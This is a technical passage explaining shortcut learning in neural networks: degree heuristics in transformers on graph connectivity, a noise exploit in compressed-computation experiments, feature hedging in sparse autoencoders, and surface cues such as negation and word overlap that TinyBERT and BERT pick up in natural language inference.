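Trained models had the same limit, even though their weights could be negative. On 24-node graphs, simplified two-layer models were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 steps apart, but not on more distant pairs. For simplified three-layer models on 64-node graphs, the cutoff was 27 steps. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

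### Two channels in the weights

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so renumbering them should only renumber the output. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer has this symmetry and the weights are nonnegative, each weight matrix has the form

W = A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J,

where J is a matrix filled with 1s, and A and B are small matrices of learned numbers. The symbol ⊗ (the Kronecker product) means that each n × n block of W contains a copy of I multiplied by one entry of A, plus a copy of J multiplied by one entry of B. With one layer and eight nodes, W has 256 entries, but under this symmetry just eight numbers determine them all.

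The two parts do very different things. With one layer, A ⊗ I contributes the scores

a₁₁I + (a₁₂ + a₂₁)M + a₂₂M²,

which are zero for any two nodes more than two steps apart. This is the algorithm channel, which combines information from neighbours and builds up the powers of M.

B ⊗ J gives nodes i and k the score

b₁₁ + b₁₂d_k + b₂₁d_i + b₂₂d_i d_k,

where d_i is the degree of node i, meaning its number of edges, including the self-loop. This is the heuristic channel. It gives every pair a positive score, whether or not a path joins them, and the score is higher for nodes with many edges. In deeper layers it can also use the number of longer walks from each node, which measures how busy the surrounding area is.

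None of these counts can solve the two-chain test, because the fifth node of one chain has as many edges, and as many walks of any length, as the fifth node of the other. The heuristic channel therefore connects both nodes equally strongly to the first node of the first chain, although only one is on that chain.

### What strengthens or weakens the heuristic

The balance between the channels depends on the loss. Ye and colleagues turn the model's output z for a pair into a probability of connection, φ = 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a positive constant. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Raising z increases the loss at a rate of α for a disconnected pair and reduces it at a rate of α(1 − φ)/φ for a connected pair. The second rate is 99α when φ is 1%, α when φ is 50%, and only about 0.01α when φ is 99%.

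Raising B raises z for many pairs at once. This helps if the total improvement on connected pairs outweighs the total harm on disconnected ones, averaged over the training graphs.

At the start of training, the model gives most connected pairs a low probability, so the gains are large and both channels grow. This phase lasted only about 200 of 10,000 steps for a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs. Once the model gives the easy connected pairs a high probability, it can gain little more from them, but the penalty for false connections remains. In this second phase, the effect on B depends on the kind of graph.

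Suppose a one-layer model trains on the five-node path. The algorithm channel cannot connect the two ends, however large A becomes, so the predicted probability that they are connected stays very low and the gain from raising B stays large. The graph has no disconnected pairs, for which raising B would increase the loss. Any connected graph with nodes too far apart for the model to connect strengthens the heuristic in this way.

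If the graph consists of two separate three-node chains, the algorithm channel can handle every connected pair. Once it does, raising B mostly adds false connections between the chains. Disconnected graphs whose paths are all within reach therefore weaken the heuristic. A disconnected graph with some paths beyond reach can strengthen or weaken it, depending on which effect is larger.

Ye and colleagues prove that if the harm outweighs the gain at a point where training settles, B must be zero there. The revised paper, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, includes a proof that a standard form of gradient descent, with a small penalty on large weights, approaches such points. But the proof doesn't establish how many out-of-reach graphs are needed for the harm to outweigh the gain, because both depend on the probabilities the model has learned.

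This explains how training on graphs beyond the model's reach can ruin its performance on graphs within reach. The model uses the same weights for every graph, so if training raises B to connect the ends of long paths, B also adds false connections everywhere else. A chain of ten nodes has nine edges, which is exactly the reach of two layers, so the two-layer transformer could have solved the two-chain test.

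### Training only on graphs within reach

The remedy is therefore to remove graphs with a diameter above 3^L from the training data. To test it, Ye and colleagues trained one-layer simplified models on 4,096 random eight-node graphs with an edge probability of 20%. The weights started out random and unconstrained, but training brought them close to the form A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J, so the researchers could calculate how much of the weights' energy (the sum of their squares) belonged to each channel.

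When they trained on all the graphs, the heuristic's share rose and then fell, but the algorithm never fully replaced it. The algorithm's share rose to nearly 100% when they trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3.

The same remedy worked on the standard two-layer transformer that had failed earlier. When trained only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it learned to solve the two-chain test and did better on the two cliques. This is the best evidence that long paths in the training data caused the original failure, because only the selection of training graphs changed.

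Removing too many graphs also caused problems. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer models, which can reach three steps, with different limits on the diameter of the training graphs. With a limit of 2, the models could solve two chains of length 2 but not two of length 3. They did well on both with a limit of 3 and struggled on both with a limit of 4. The results also varied with the edge probability.

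Ye and colleagues interpret the failure with a limit of 2 as the models being unable to extrapolate to longer paths. However, they count a chain's length in nodes in their 20-node test. If they do the same in this test, a chain of length 3 has only two edges, and the models failed on paths no longer than those in their training data.

The filter doesn't have to be perfect. When the researchers mixed in a small proportion of out-of-reach graphs, one-layer models still got the two-chain test completely right as long as the algorithm channel had more than about 90% of the energy. Below that, accuracy on individual pairs fell roughly in line with the algorithm channel's share. The theory predicts some tolerance, since the harm from false connections in disconnected graphs can outweigh the gain from a few long paths.

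### Why more layers did not help

Deeper models also failed when trained on the unfiltered 20-node graphs, which is harder to explain. Three layers can reach 27 steps, and a path through 20 nodes has at most 19 edges, so every training graph was within these models' reach. Long paths therefore cannot have strengthened the heuristic in the way the theory describes.

Based on experiments with one-layer models, Ye and colleagues argue that models also need training graphs at the limit of what they can handle. Graphs with 20 nodes never reach that limit for a three-layer model. This might explain the failure, but they haven't proved it. If they are right, the remedy is harder to apply, because the training data must be neither too hard nor too easy for the model.

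The proofs also assume that the weights are nonnegative, that every layer treats all nodes alike, and that the loss uses the particular formula for φ. The training graphs are random, with some chance of being disconnected, and the analysis of training averages over all of them instead of using a finite sample. The simplified model leaves out parts of a real transformer, such as the feed-forward layers.

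Ye and colleagues checked some of this on standard transformers, which treated nodes almost alike, had the same nine-step limit, and benefited from the filter. But they measured the energy of the two channels only in simplified models, so the evidence that the standard transformer relied on node degrees is indirect. The capacity proof for two layers also applies only to graphs with at least 23 nodes, slightly more than the 20 in these graphs.

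Saparov, Pawar and colleagues also found that the choice of training graphs matters. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), they trained small transformers on connectivity problems, and the models could learn to search if given the right training distribution. According to Ye and colleagues, the same work found that learning became harder as the graphs grew.

### Repeating a layer

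A looped transformer applies the same layer several times, so running more loops after training can increase its reach. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a simplified looped transformer on graph connectivity and found that the heuristic can return in a different form.

Their model starts with a matrix P that averages each node with its neighbours. Repeating this step spreads the average evenly over each component but never outside it. Each loop triples the number of steps, and after t loops the model has computed

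E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E),

where every entry of E is 1 divided by the number of nodes. E is therefore a scaled version of J and treats all pairs alike. The learned number γ determines how much information about the graph survives.

If training uses K loops, the best γ makes the factor in front of the brackets equal to κ/(κ + δ) after the last loop. Here κ is the average number of components beyond the first, and δ measures the average error left by incomplete averaging. This gives an exact version of the balance that Ye and colleagues described. Disconnected training graphs increase κ and preserve the information about the graph, while incomplete averaging increases δ and shifts the output towards E.

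Every extra loop makes this shift larger. For example, if the factor is 0.8 after three training loops, it falls to 0.50 after a fourth, 0.13 after a fifth and 0.002 after a sixth. Extra loops help the model follow longer paths, but eventually the output is so close to E that the model connects everything.

Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on separate four-node paths and tested it on two separate 16-node paths. It classified every pair of nodes correctly with six loops, but missed connections with fewer loops and predicted false ones with more.

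The bias remained even though the training graphs were within the model's reach. Their paths had only three edges, and three loops can reach 27 steps. Ye and colleagues' model only has to give connected pairs a positive output, whereas this one also has to match the exact averages, which takes many more steps. More training loops reduce δ but can make training harder. From one starting point, models with up to four loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight barely improved.

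### Writing out the search

A model can also get past the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers that search for a path in a directed graph (one whose edges can be followed only one way) and output each node they visit. The models use depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the target or a dead end, then backs up and tries another.

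Two layers can do this on a graph of any size if the model is wide enough. The required size (the number of attention heads times the width times the numerical precision) grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, N. A single layer would need a size proportional to N² on graphs with many edges. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that two-layer models can learn the search from suitably chosen training examples and apply it to new graphs.

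A model with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps before choosing a branch, which is two steps for three layers and five for five layers. It does not need to look ahead along the whole path, because the written steps record where it has already been. Ye and colleagues deliberately excluded written steps, so their 3^L limit applies only to models that have to answer in a single pass.

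## Too few neurons: exploiting noise in the targets

A neuron applies one simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. If a task requires more nonlinear functions than a network has neurons, the network must either leave some out or spread each one over several shared neurons. In 2025, a small network appeared to have learned to spread functions over shared neurons, because its loss was lower than it could have reached by computing one function per neuron and leaving out the rest. The lower loss turned out to come from a fixed pattern of noise in the values the network was trained to output.

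### Superposition

Networks often represent a feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in activation space. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so a network that stores more than d features has to let some of their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this superposition. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with it.

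Their model compresses a list of features x to a shorter list h = Wx, then rebuilds x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). For example, it can compress two features to one number with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If the features are 0.7 and 0, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0, which are both right. If the features are 0.7 and 0.5, then h = 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, which are both wrong. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are active in one example out of 10,000.

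Elhage and colleagues trained such a model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

Storing features is easier than computing with them. A network computes in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a network by hand that computes the logical AND of every pair of features in this way. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for tasks of this kind the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m log m), where m is the number of functions. The bound allows for far fewer neurons than functions,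 but it doesn't show whether training would find such a solution.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 100 inputs and one layer of 50 ReLU neurons to test a method that splits a network's weights into parts with separate jobs. Each input was zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The target for each input xᵢ was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection supplied the xᵢ term by adding the inputs directly to the neurons' output, so the neurons only had to supply the 100 ReLUs.

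The naive solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. For an ignored input, the error is ReLU(x). Its square is 0 for the negative half of the range and averages 1/3 over the positive half, so the mean squared error is 1/6. Averaging this with the 50 perfect functions gives 1/12, or 0.0833. (This is the loss per active input, because inactive inputs cause no error in the naive solution.)

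The trained network reached about 0.06, and its weights did not favour any of the 100 inputs. When Braun and colleagues set one input to 1, the matching output was about 1.6 instead of 2. The network seemed to be approximating all 100 functions instead of computing 50 perfectly. Their decomposition method also split the layer into parts that each handled one of the 100 functions.

They called this compressed computation rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than a network computing in superposition should.

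### The mixing matrix

Before the inputs reached the neurons, the network mapped each one to a random direction in 1,000 dimensions. These directions stayed fixed during training, and the network also used them to read off the outputs. If the rows of E are these directions, the residual connection turns the input vector x into EEᵀx. This would equal x if the directions were at right angles, but random directions in 1,000 dimensions have inner products of around 1/√1000, or 0.03. Each active input therefore leaks slightly into the other 99 outputs.

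To reach the target, the neurons have to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real target is

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EEᵀ.

The mixing matrix M adds a little of every input to the target of every other input. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) trained a layer of 50 neurons on these targets, without the embedding or the residual connection, and got the same results. Replacing M with a random symmetric matrix gave almost the same loss.

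Surprisingly, an extra term in the target makes the task easier. To see why, suppose one input is active at a time, with a positive value. The layer has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input or an output), so doubling the input doubles the output. We can then describe the network by a 100 × 100 matrix A, whose column j lists the outputs when input j is 1. Every column is a weighted sum of the same 50 vectors of output weights, one per neuron, so A has rank at most 50.

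Without M, the ideal A is the identity matrix I. Any matrix of rank 50 differs from I by a total squared error of at least 50. The naive solution, which gets 50 columns right and leaves the other 50 at zero, already has this minimum error. So if one input is active at a time, no setting of the weights can bring the loss on clean targets below 0.0833.

With M, the ideal A is I + M. The identity matrix treats all directions alike, so no choice of 50 directions is better than another. I + M stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the network can reproduce the 50 most stretched ones and lose only the 50 most shrunk. If M is random and symmetric, its entries have standard deviation σ, and the network outputs zero for negative inputs, the lowest possible loss is roughly

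0.083 − 1.4σ + 25σ².

The second term is the gain from choosing good directions, and the third is the loss added by the parts of M that the network can't reproduce. The minimum is 0.063, at σ = 0.028. This is only a guide, because ReLU activations can't be negative, which rules out some tables of rank 50. But 0.063 is close to the trained network's loss, and 0.028 is close to the 0.03 that the random embedding happened to produce.

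### Removing the noise

Bhagat and colleagues measured how the loss depends on M. With M set to zero, the trained network did not beat the naive loss. They increased σ from 0 to 0.08, training a new network at each step. The loss fell almost linearly at first and later rose.

Braun and colleagues thought the residual connection might help training without being the source of the lower loss. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M and then continued its training on clean targets. If M had only helped training find a good way to compute the ReLUs, the network's loss should have stayed below the naive loss, but it immediately rose to that level or above.

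The weights also depended on M. The neurons read from and wrote to directions that lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace, spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. These are the directions that I + M stretches. M itself has no sharp drop after its fiftieth dimension, so the number 50 must come from the number of neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues then built a network from M alone, without training. They applied semi-nonnegative matrix factorization to I + M, which approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices, one with no negative entries. This gave them weights for a 50-neuron network whose loss was below the naive loss for some values of σ.

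This network did not fully match the trained one, which had a lower loss, beat the naive solution over a wider range of σ, and had sparser weights. The entries of the trained network's combined weight matrix were strongly correlated with those of M, but Bhagat and colleagues could not explain the exact relationship. They also could not explain why lowering the rank of M reduced the loss in some settings and increased it in others.

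### An offset for dense inputs

Bhagat and colleagues found a different solution when each input was active at least 20% of the time. The network used one neuron for each of about half the functions and barely responded to the inputs of the others. It beat the naive loss, even on clean targets, by adding a small offset to the outputs of those other functions.

The offset helps because ReLU(x) is never negative. If an input is active with probability p, its target averages p/4, so always answering p/4 is better than always answering 0. This lowers the naive loss by a fraction of 3p/8, which is 7.5% for p = 20% and 37.5% if the inputs are always active. Like the majority baseline, the offset improves the score without using the relevant input.

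The network had no bias terms, so it could not add a constant directly. It could approximate one by giving every neuron a small positive weight to each neglected output, because the sum of many active neurons is fairly steady. A version with hand-set weights matched or beat the trained networks. At 10% or below, no offset beat the naive loss, probably because too few neurons are active at once for their sum to be steady.

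These two kinds of solution also explain why Braun and colleagues suspected that sparsity mattered less than expected. They had tested each network only at the input probability used to train it, so they were unknowingly comparing different solutions.

### Whether the noise was a dataset bias

The dataset was clean, with independent inputs and targets of exactly x + ReLU(x). M came from the architecture, so collecting different examples would not have removed it. But M affected the neurons much as a dataset bias would, because it was a fixed regularity in what they had to produce. A network that relied on M lost its advantage when M disappeared. The metal token on the chest X-rays similarly came from the equipment, not the disease.

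Correcting the leakage helped the network as a whole approximate x + ReLU(x). In a naive network with the same noisy residual connection, which computed 50 ReLUs perfectly but did nothing about M, the leakage would have added about 0.033 to the loss, for a total of 0.117. The trained network's total loss was roughly half that.

Treating a loss below 0.0833 as evidence of computation in superposition was a mistake. The network had found a shortcut only relative to the researchers' intended task of computing more ReLUs than the network had neurons. The clean targets worked as a conflict set for that task because a rule that fits M no longer helps on them.

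### Changing what the loss rewards

A commenter on Bhagat and colleagues' post suggested that squared error was the wrong loss for producing superposition, and that one option was a loss that penalizes outlying errors more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, which made M zero, and trained 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs with the average fourth power of the error as the loss.

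A simpler problem shows why the exponent matters. Suppose a network has to store three features in two dimensions and read them out linearly, and exactly one feature is active at a time, with value 1. It can store two features perfectly and drop the third. It then makes an error of 1 a third of the time, so its average loss is 1/3 for any exponent. Or it can point the three features at the corners of an equilateral triangle. With the best scaling, the active feature's output is 2/3 and the others are −1/3, so all three outputs are always wrong by 1/3. The sum of squares is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, the same as the first solution's loss. But the sum of fourth powers is 3 × 1/81 = 1/27, which is a ninth of the first solution's loss.

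The 50-neuron network behaved the same way. With squared error, it still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest, but with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it handled them all about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this evenness by the coefficient of variation of the error across features (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the higher exponents. Measured by fourth-power loss, the naive solution was about 28 times worse than the trained network, and adding an offset to it only reduced this to 26 times.

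They also worked out how the network does it. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which acts as a codeword, and has a slightly negative weight to all the other neurons. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. There are over two million ways to choose five neurons out of 50, so 100 codewords can easily differ and overlap little. The output weights approximately invert the input weights, so each codeword produces its own feature.

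To check that the codeword identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations to the neurons in another input's codeword. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the network's largest output was then the one for the second input. Networks with hand-designed codes came within 12% of the trained network's loss.

When one input is active, the matching output is about 0.81 times what it should be. Because the codewords overlap, each active input leaks into other outputs, and shrinking all the outputs reduces the leakage. The earlier argument about rank implies that if 50 neurons give all 100 functions a slope of 0.81, leakage from an input of 1 must cause an average error of at least 0.08 (root mean square) in the other 99 outputs.

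These small errors add up over 99 outputs. With one input active at a time, the network's total squared error must be at least 38% higher than the naive solution's. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's comparison of features omits these errors because it measures each feature's error only when its own input is positive. The network that shares its neurons is worse than the one that ignores half the functions under the original loss, but far better under the fourth-power loss, because an error of 0.08 raised to the fourth power is only 0.00004.

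Fifty neurons were therefore always enough to approximate all 100 functions, but not with a lower squared error than the naive solution, so whether the network looked underpowered depended on which errors the loss penalized.

Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two-thirds of the variation in the large input weights. The rest is unexplained. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons. Its errors were again spread evenly, but they did not check whether it used the same kind of code. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts their conclusion that the smaller network computes in superposition.

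### Every pair of inputs

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, a task Hänni and colleagues had solved by hand. The standard network had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs. Three inputs were active in each example, so only three of the 4,950 answers were 1, and a network that always answered 0 would have been right 99.94% of the time. Newgas removed this shortcut by weighting the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs counted equally as groups.

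The networks learned to share neurons, but differently from the network Hänni and colleagues built by hand, in which each neuron uses only a few inputs. In the trained networks, every neuron used every input, with a weight that was positive or negative, seemingly at random. Typical values were 0.1 for about three-quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest.

For any two inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups by the signs of the two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the neurons in each group have the following activations.

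| Inputs | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. The same neurons fall into different groups for each of the other pairs, so one layer can compute AND for all 4,950 pairs. Other active inputs add noise, which the output weights reduce by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise grows with the square of the number of active inputs and shrinks in proportion to the number of neurons.

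With ten or more active inputs, the noise became too large for some networks, especially those with no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks learned to output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which gives 0, 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0, 0 and 1. Under the equal weighting, 0.4 is the multiple of the sum that minimizes the squared error. This additive rule partly solves the task without needing any nonlinear function of the pair.

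Too few neurons can't be the whole reason for the sharing. The networks learned the noisy shared circuit even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own neuron and get every answer right.

### Feature hedging

A shortage of neurons also affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study the internals of large models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce another network's activations using a layer of units called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each latent represents one feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that latents mix correlated features when there are fewer latents than features.

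They demonstrated this with two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with a single latent. The first feature was active 25% of the time, and they varied how often the second was active with and without the first.

| Relation between the features | Second active when first is | Second active when first is not | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
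| Second requires first | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The same, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, its share in the latent was about a quarter of the first feature's. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help in that case, because mixing in the second feature didn't make the latent fire more often. Autoencoders with two latents learned the two correlated features correctly.

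Chanin and colleagues trace the mixing to squared error, as a second version of their example shows. Suppose the first feature occurs alone in 30% of examples and with the second in 10%. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, it misses the second whenever that occurs, and the average squared error is 0.10. The best direction contains about 0.3 of the second feature for each unit of the first and lowers the error to 0.07. This direction adds a small error when the first feature occurs alone but reduces the error much more when both occur.

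This direction is the first term of a singular value decomposition, like the popularity order in the one-dimensional recommender. Correlation has much the same role here as M did for the 50 neurons. Some mixed directions fit the data better than any single feature, but only when the features are correlated.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in autoencoders trained on language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing its training. If the old latents had absorbed parts of features that the autoencoder had no room to represent separately, those parts should move to the new latents. The team therefore measured how much more the old latents changed along the new latents' directions than along random directions.

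On Google's Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much worse in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still present at 65,536. In one case, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose component along the new latent's direction fell most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

Making the autoencoder wider reduces hedging but worsens another fault, feature absorption, in which a specific latent stops a general one from firing. For example, a latent for American cities may fail to fire on "Detroit" because another latent already responds to that city. The sparsity penalty causes this because it is lower when one latent is active than when two are.

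## Small language models and surface cues in text

Researchers test small language models by checking whether they still give the right answer when a superficial cue points to a wrong one. They rely on such tests because nobody can write down the function that a model should compute to read English. Without that function, nobody has been able to prove that a model is too small for the task, as can be done for XOR and graph connectivity. Much of this work uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

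### Natural language inference and its cues

In natural language inference, the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right answer is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. For example, the premise "A man is asleep on the train" entails "A man is asleep", contradicts "Nobody on the train is asleep", and is neutral with respect to "The man is going home".

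MNLI, the standard English dataset for natural language inference, has 433,000 labelled pairs. The three answers are about equally common, so chance level and the majority baseline are both about 33%. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and their habits left cues in the data. Negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it, so words like "not" and "never" in the hypothesis suggest contradiction. Workers could also easily write something that follows from a sentence by reusing its words, so high word overlap between the two sentences suggests entailment.

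McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS in 2019 to separate word overlap from meaning. The two sentences in each of its 30,000 pairs share most of their words, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. The other pairs, such as "the cat caught a mouse" and "the mouse caught a cat", form a conflict set for the overlap rule. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance level is 50%.

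### A model with four million parameters

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues trained two pretrained language models on MNLI: TinyBERT, which has two layers and about 4 million parameters, and BERT-base, which has 110 million. TinyBERT scored 66.9% on MNLI, twice the chance level. On HANS, it scored 99.8% where word overlap gives the right answer and 0.4% where it doesn't, which averages to chance. BERT-base scored 84.5% on MNLI, and 98.1% and 26.7% on the two halves of HANS. It did much better than TinyBERT on the second half but still got most of those examples wrong.

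TinyBERT must have been using something in the sentences, because a model that always answered "entailment" would get almost the same HANS scores but only about 33% on MNLI.

To find out what, Sanh and colleagues took 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence and sorted them by hand.

| TinyBERT's wrong answer | Share of the 1,000 errors | Share with the matching cue |
|---|---|---|
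| Contradiction | 46% | 43% (negation in the hypothesis) |
| Entailment | 51% | 43% (at least five shared words) |
| Neutral | 3% | – |

The two known cues therefore match 86% of the errors. In one of these errors, the premise describes Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything." TinyBERT predicted contradiction instead of entailment. In another, the premise is about conservatives and the hypothesis makes the same statement about Democrats. TinyBERT wrongly predicted entailment.

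The sorting covers only errors, so it doesn't show how often the cues occur in other examples. Long sentences can also easily meet the threshold of five shared words. The researchers were looking for cues they already knew about, but they also noticed that words like "dull" and "boring" in the hypothesis often led TinyBERT to answer "contradiction".

TinyBERT may also have learned some of the intended task. On MNLI Hard, which contains only test items that a classifier reading just the hypothesis gets wrong, it scored 46.7%, 20 points below its normal score but still above chance. Some of that accuracy could come from overlap between premise and hypothesis, which MNLI Hard doesn't control for.

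### A planted cue

In another experiment, the researchers added their own cue to 20,000 MNLI training examples by putting a digit in front of each hypothesis, with a different digit for each answer. The digit matched the right answer with a chosen probability and one of the two wrong answers otherwise. When the digit was right 90% of the time in training, TinyBERT's accuracy on the evaluation set was 0%.

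The 0% score doesn't fit the stated design. Sanh and colleagues describe the digits in the evaluation set as random and uninformative. But random digits would match the right answer about a third of the time, so a model that copied them would score about 33%. To score 0%, it would have to be wrong even when the digit was right.

The most likely explanation is that the evaluation digits always indicated a wrong answer. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, planted a similar cue and used a test set where it was always wrong, so a model that copied it would score 0%. Their BERT model's score on this set fell almost to 0% early in training.

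If this explanation is right, the experiment still shows that TinyBERT relied on the digit, but its accuracy was so low because the digit was always misleading. A digit that was just no longer informative would have lowered accuracy less.

### Training a larger model on the small model's errors

If a small model's confident errors show where a cue misleads, they can help train a larger model to rely on the cue less. Sanh and colleagues did this with a method called a product of experts:

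1. Train the small model on the dataset in the usual way, then freeze it so that its parameters no longer change.
2. For each training example, add the two models' logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). This is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities for each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1.
3. Calculate the loss from the combined probabilities, but use it to update only the larger model.
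4. After training, discard the small model and use the larger one alone.

The effect is easiest to see with two possible answers. Let w be the small model's logit for the right answer and m the larger model's. The combined probability of the right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + w)),

and the loss is −log p. Gradient descent pushes m up with a strength of 1 − p, the probability that the combined model still gives to the wrong answer.

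| Small model | Push if the larger model is undecided (m = 0) | Push if the larger model is confident and right (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong (w = −5) | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| Undecided (w = 0) | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Confident and right (w = 5) | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

When the small model gives every label about the same probability, the larger model trains as it would alone. When the small model is confident and right, the larger model learns almost nothing from the example. When the small model is confident and wrong, the larger model gets large updates, which continue even after it predicts the right label because its prediction has to outweigh the small model's error. The larger model therefore learns mostly from examples where surface cues point to the wrong label.

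Some of those examples may be mislabelled. Sanh and colleagues found that TinyBERT's confident errors fell mostly in a "hard-to-learn" group that, according to earlier research, contains many labelling mistakes.

### Gains and costs

The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over six runs. In the last row, the training loss is the product-of-experts loss plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, overlap right | HANS, overlap wrong | HANS average | MNLI Hard |
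|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 | 76.5 |
| BERT-base, both losses | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 | 77.6 |

On HANS, the product of experts raised accuracy by 30 points on examples where overlap points to the wrong label, but lowered it by 17 points where overlap points to the correct one, so the average rose by only 6 points. Much of the gain therefore came from answering "entailment" less often. Accuracy also fell by 3 points on MNLI, where the cues are useful.

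The improvement also varied among the misleading pairs. In some of them, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, as in "The judge near the lawyer slept" and "The lawyer slept". Accuracy on these rose from 10% to only 36%.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On FEVER, a task of checking claims against evidence, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on a test set that balances the known cues, but fell from 85.6% to 82.0% on the ordinary one. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, the product of experts lowered the score from 88.7 to 83.1, and it barely helped when the passages contained distracting sentences. Adding the ordinary loss improved results on both kinds of passage. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned something useful about SQuAD, so removing everything it had learned was a mistake.

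### When the small model is too good

The researchers also tried small models with up to 41.4 million parameters. As the small model grew, the larger model, BERT-base, did better on examples where word overlap misleads, up to a point, and worse on MNLI. With the 41.4-million-parameter model, BERT-base scored 97% on the misleading half of HANS, but 3% on the other half and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance. It had learned roughly the reverse of the overlap rule, which looks like excellent performance if only the misleading half is tested.

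Sanh and colleagues explain that a better small model gets more examples right with high confidence, so the larger model learns little from those examples and learns mostly from the few that the small model still gets wrong.

The formula for p suggests why accuracy could even fall below chance. Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time and the larger model can't predict when the cue will fail. The combined model fits the data best when m + w = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If the small model gives the cue's answer a probability of 90%, w is 2.2, so m is 0 and the larger model ignores the cue. But if the small model is overconfident and gives that answer 99%, w is 4.6 and m must be −2.4. Used alone, the larger model then gives the cue's answer a probability of only 8%.

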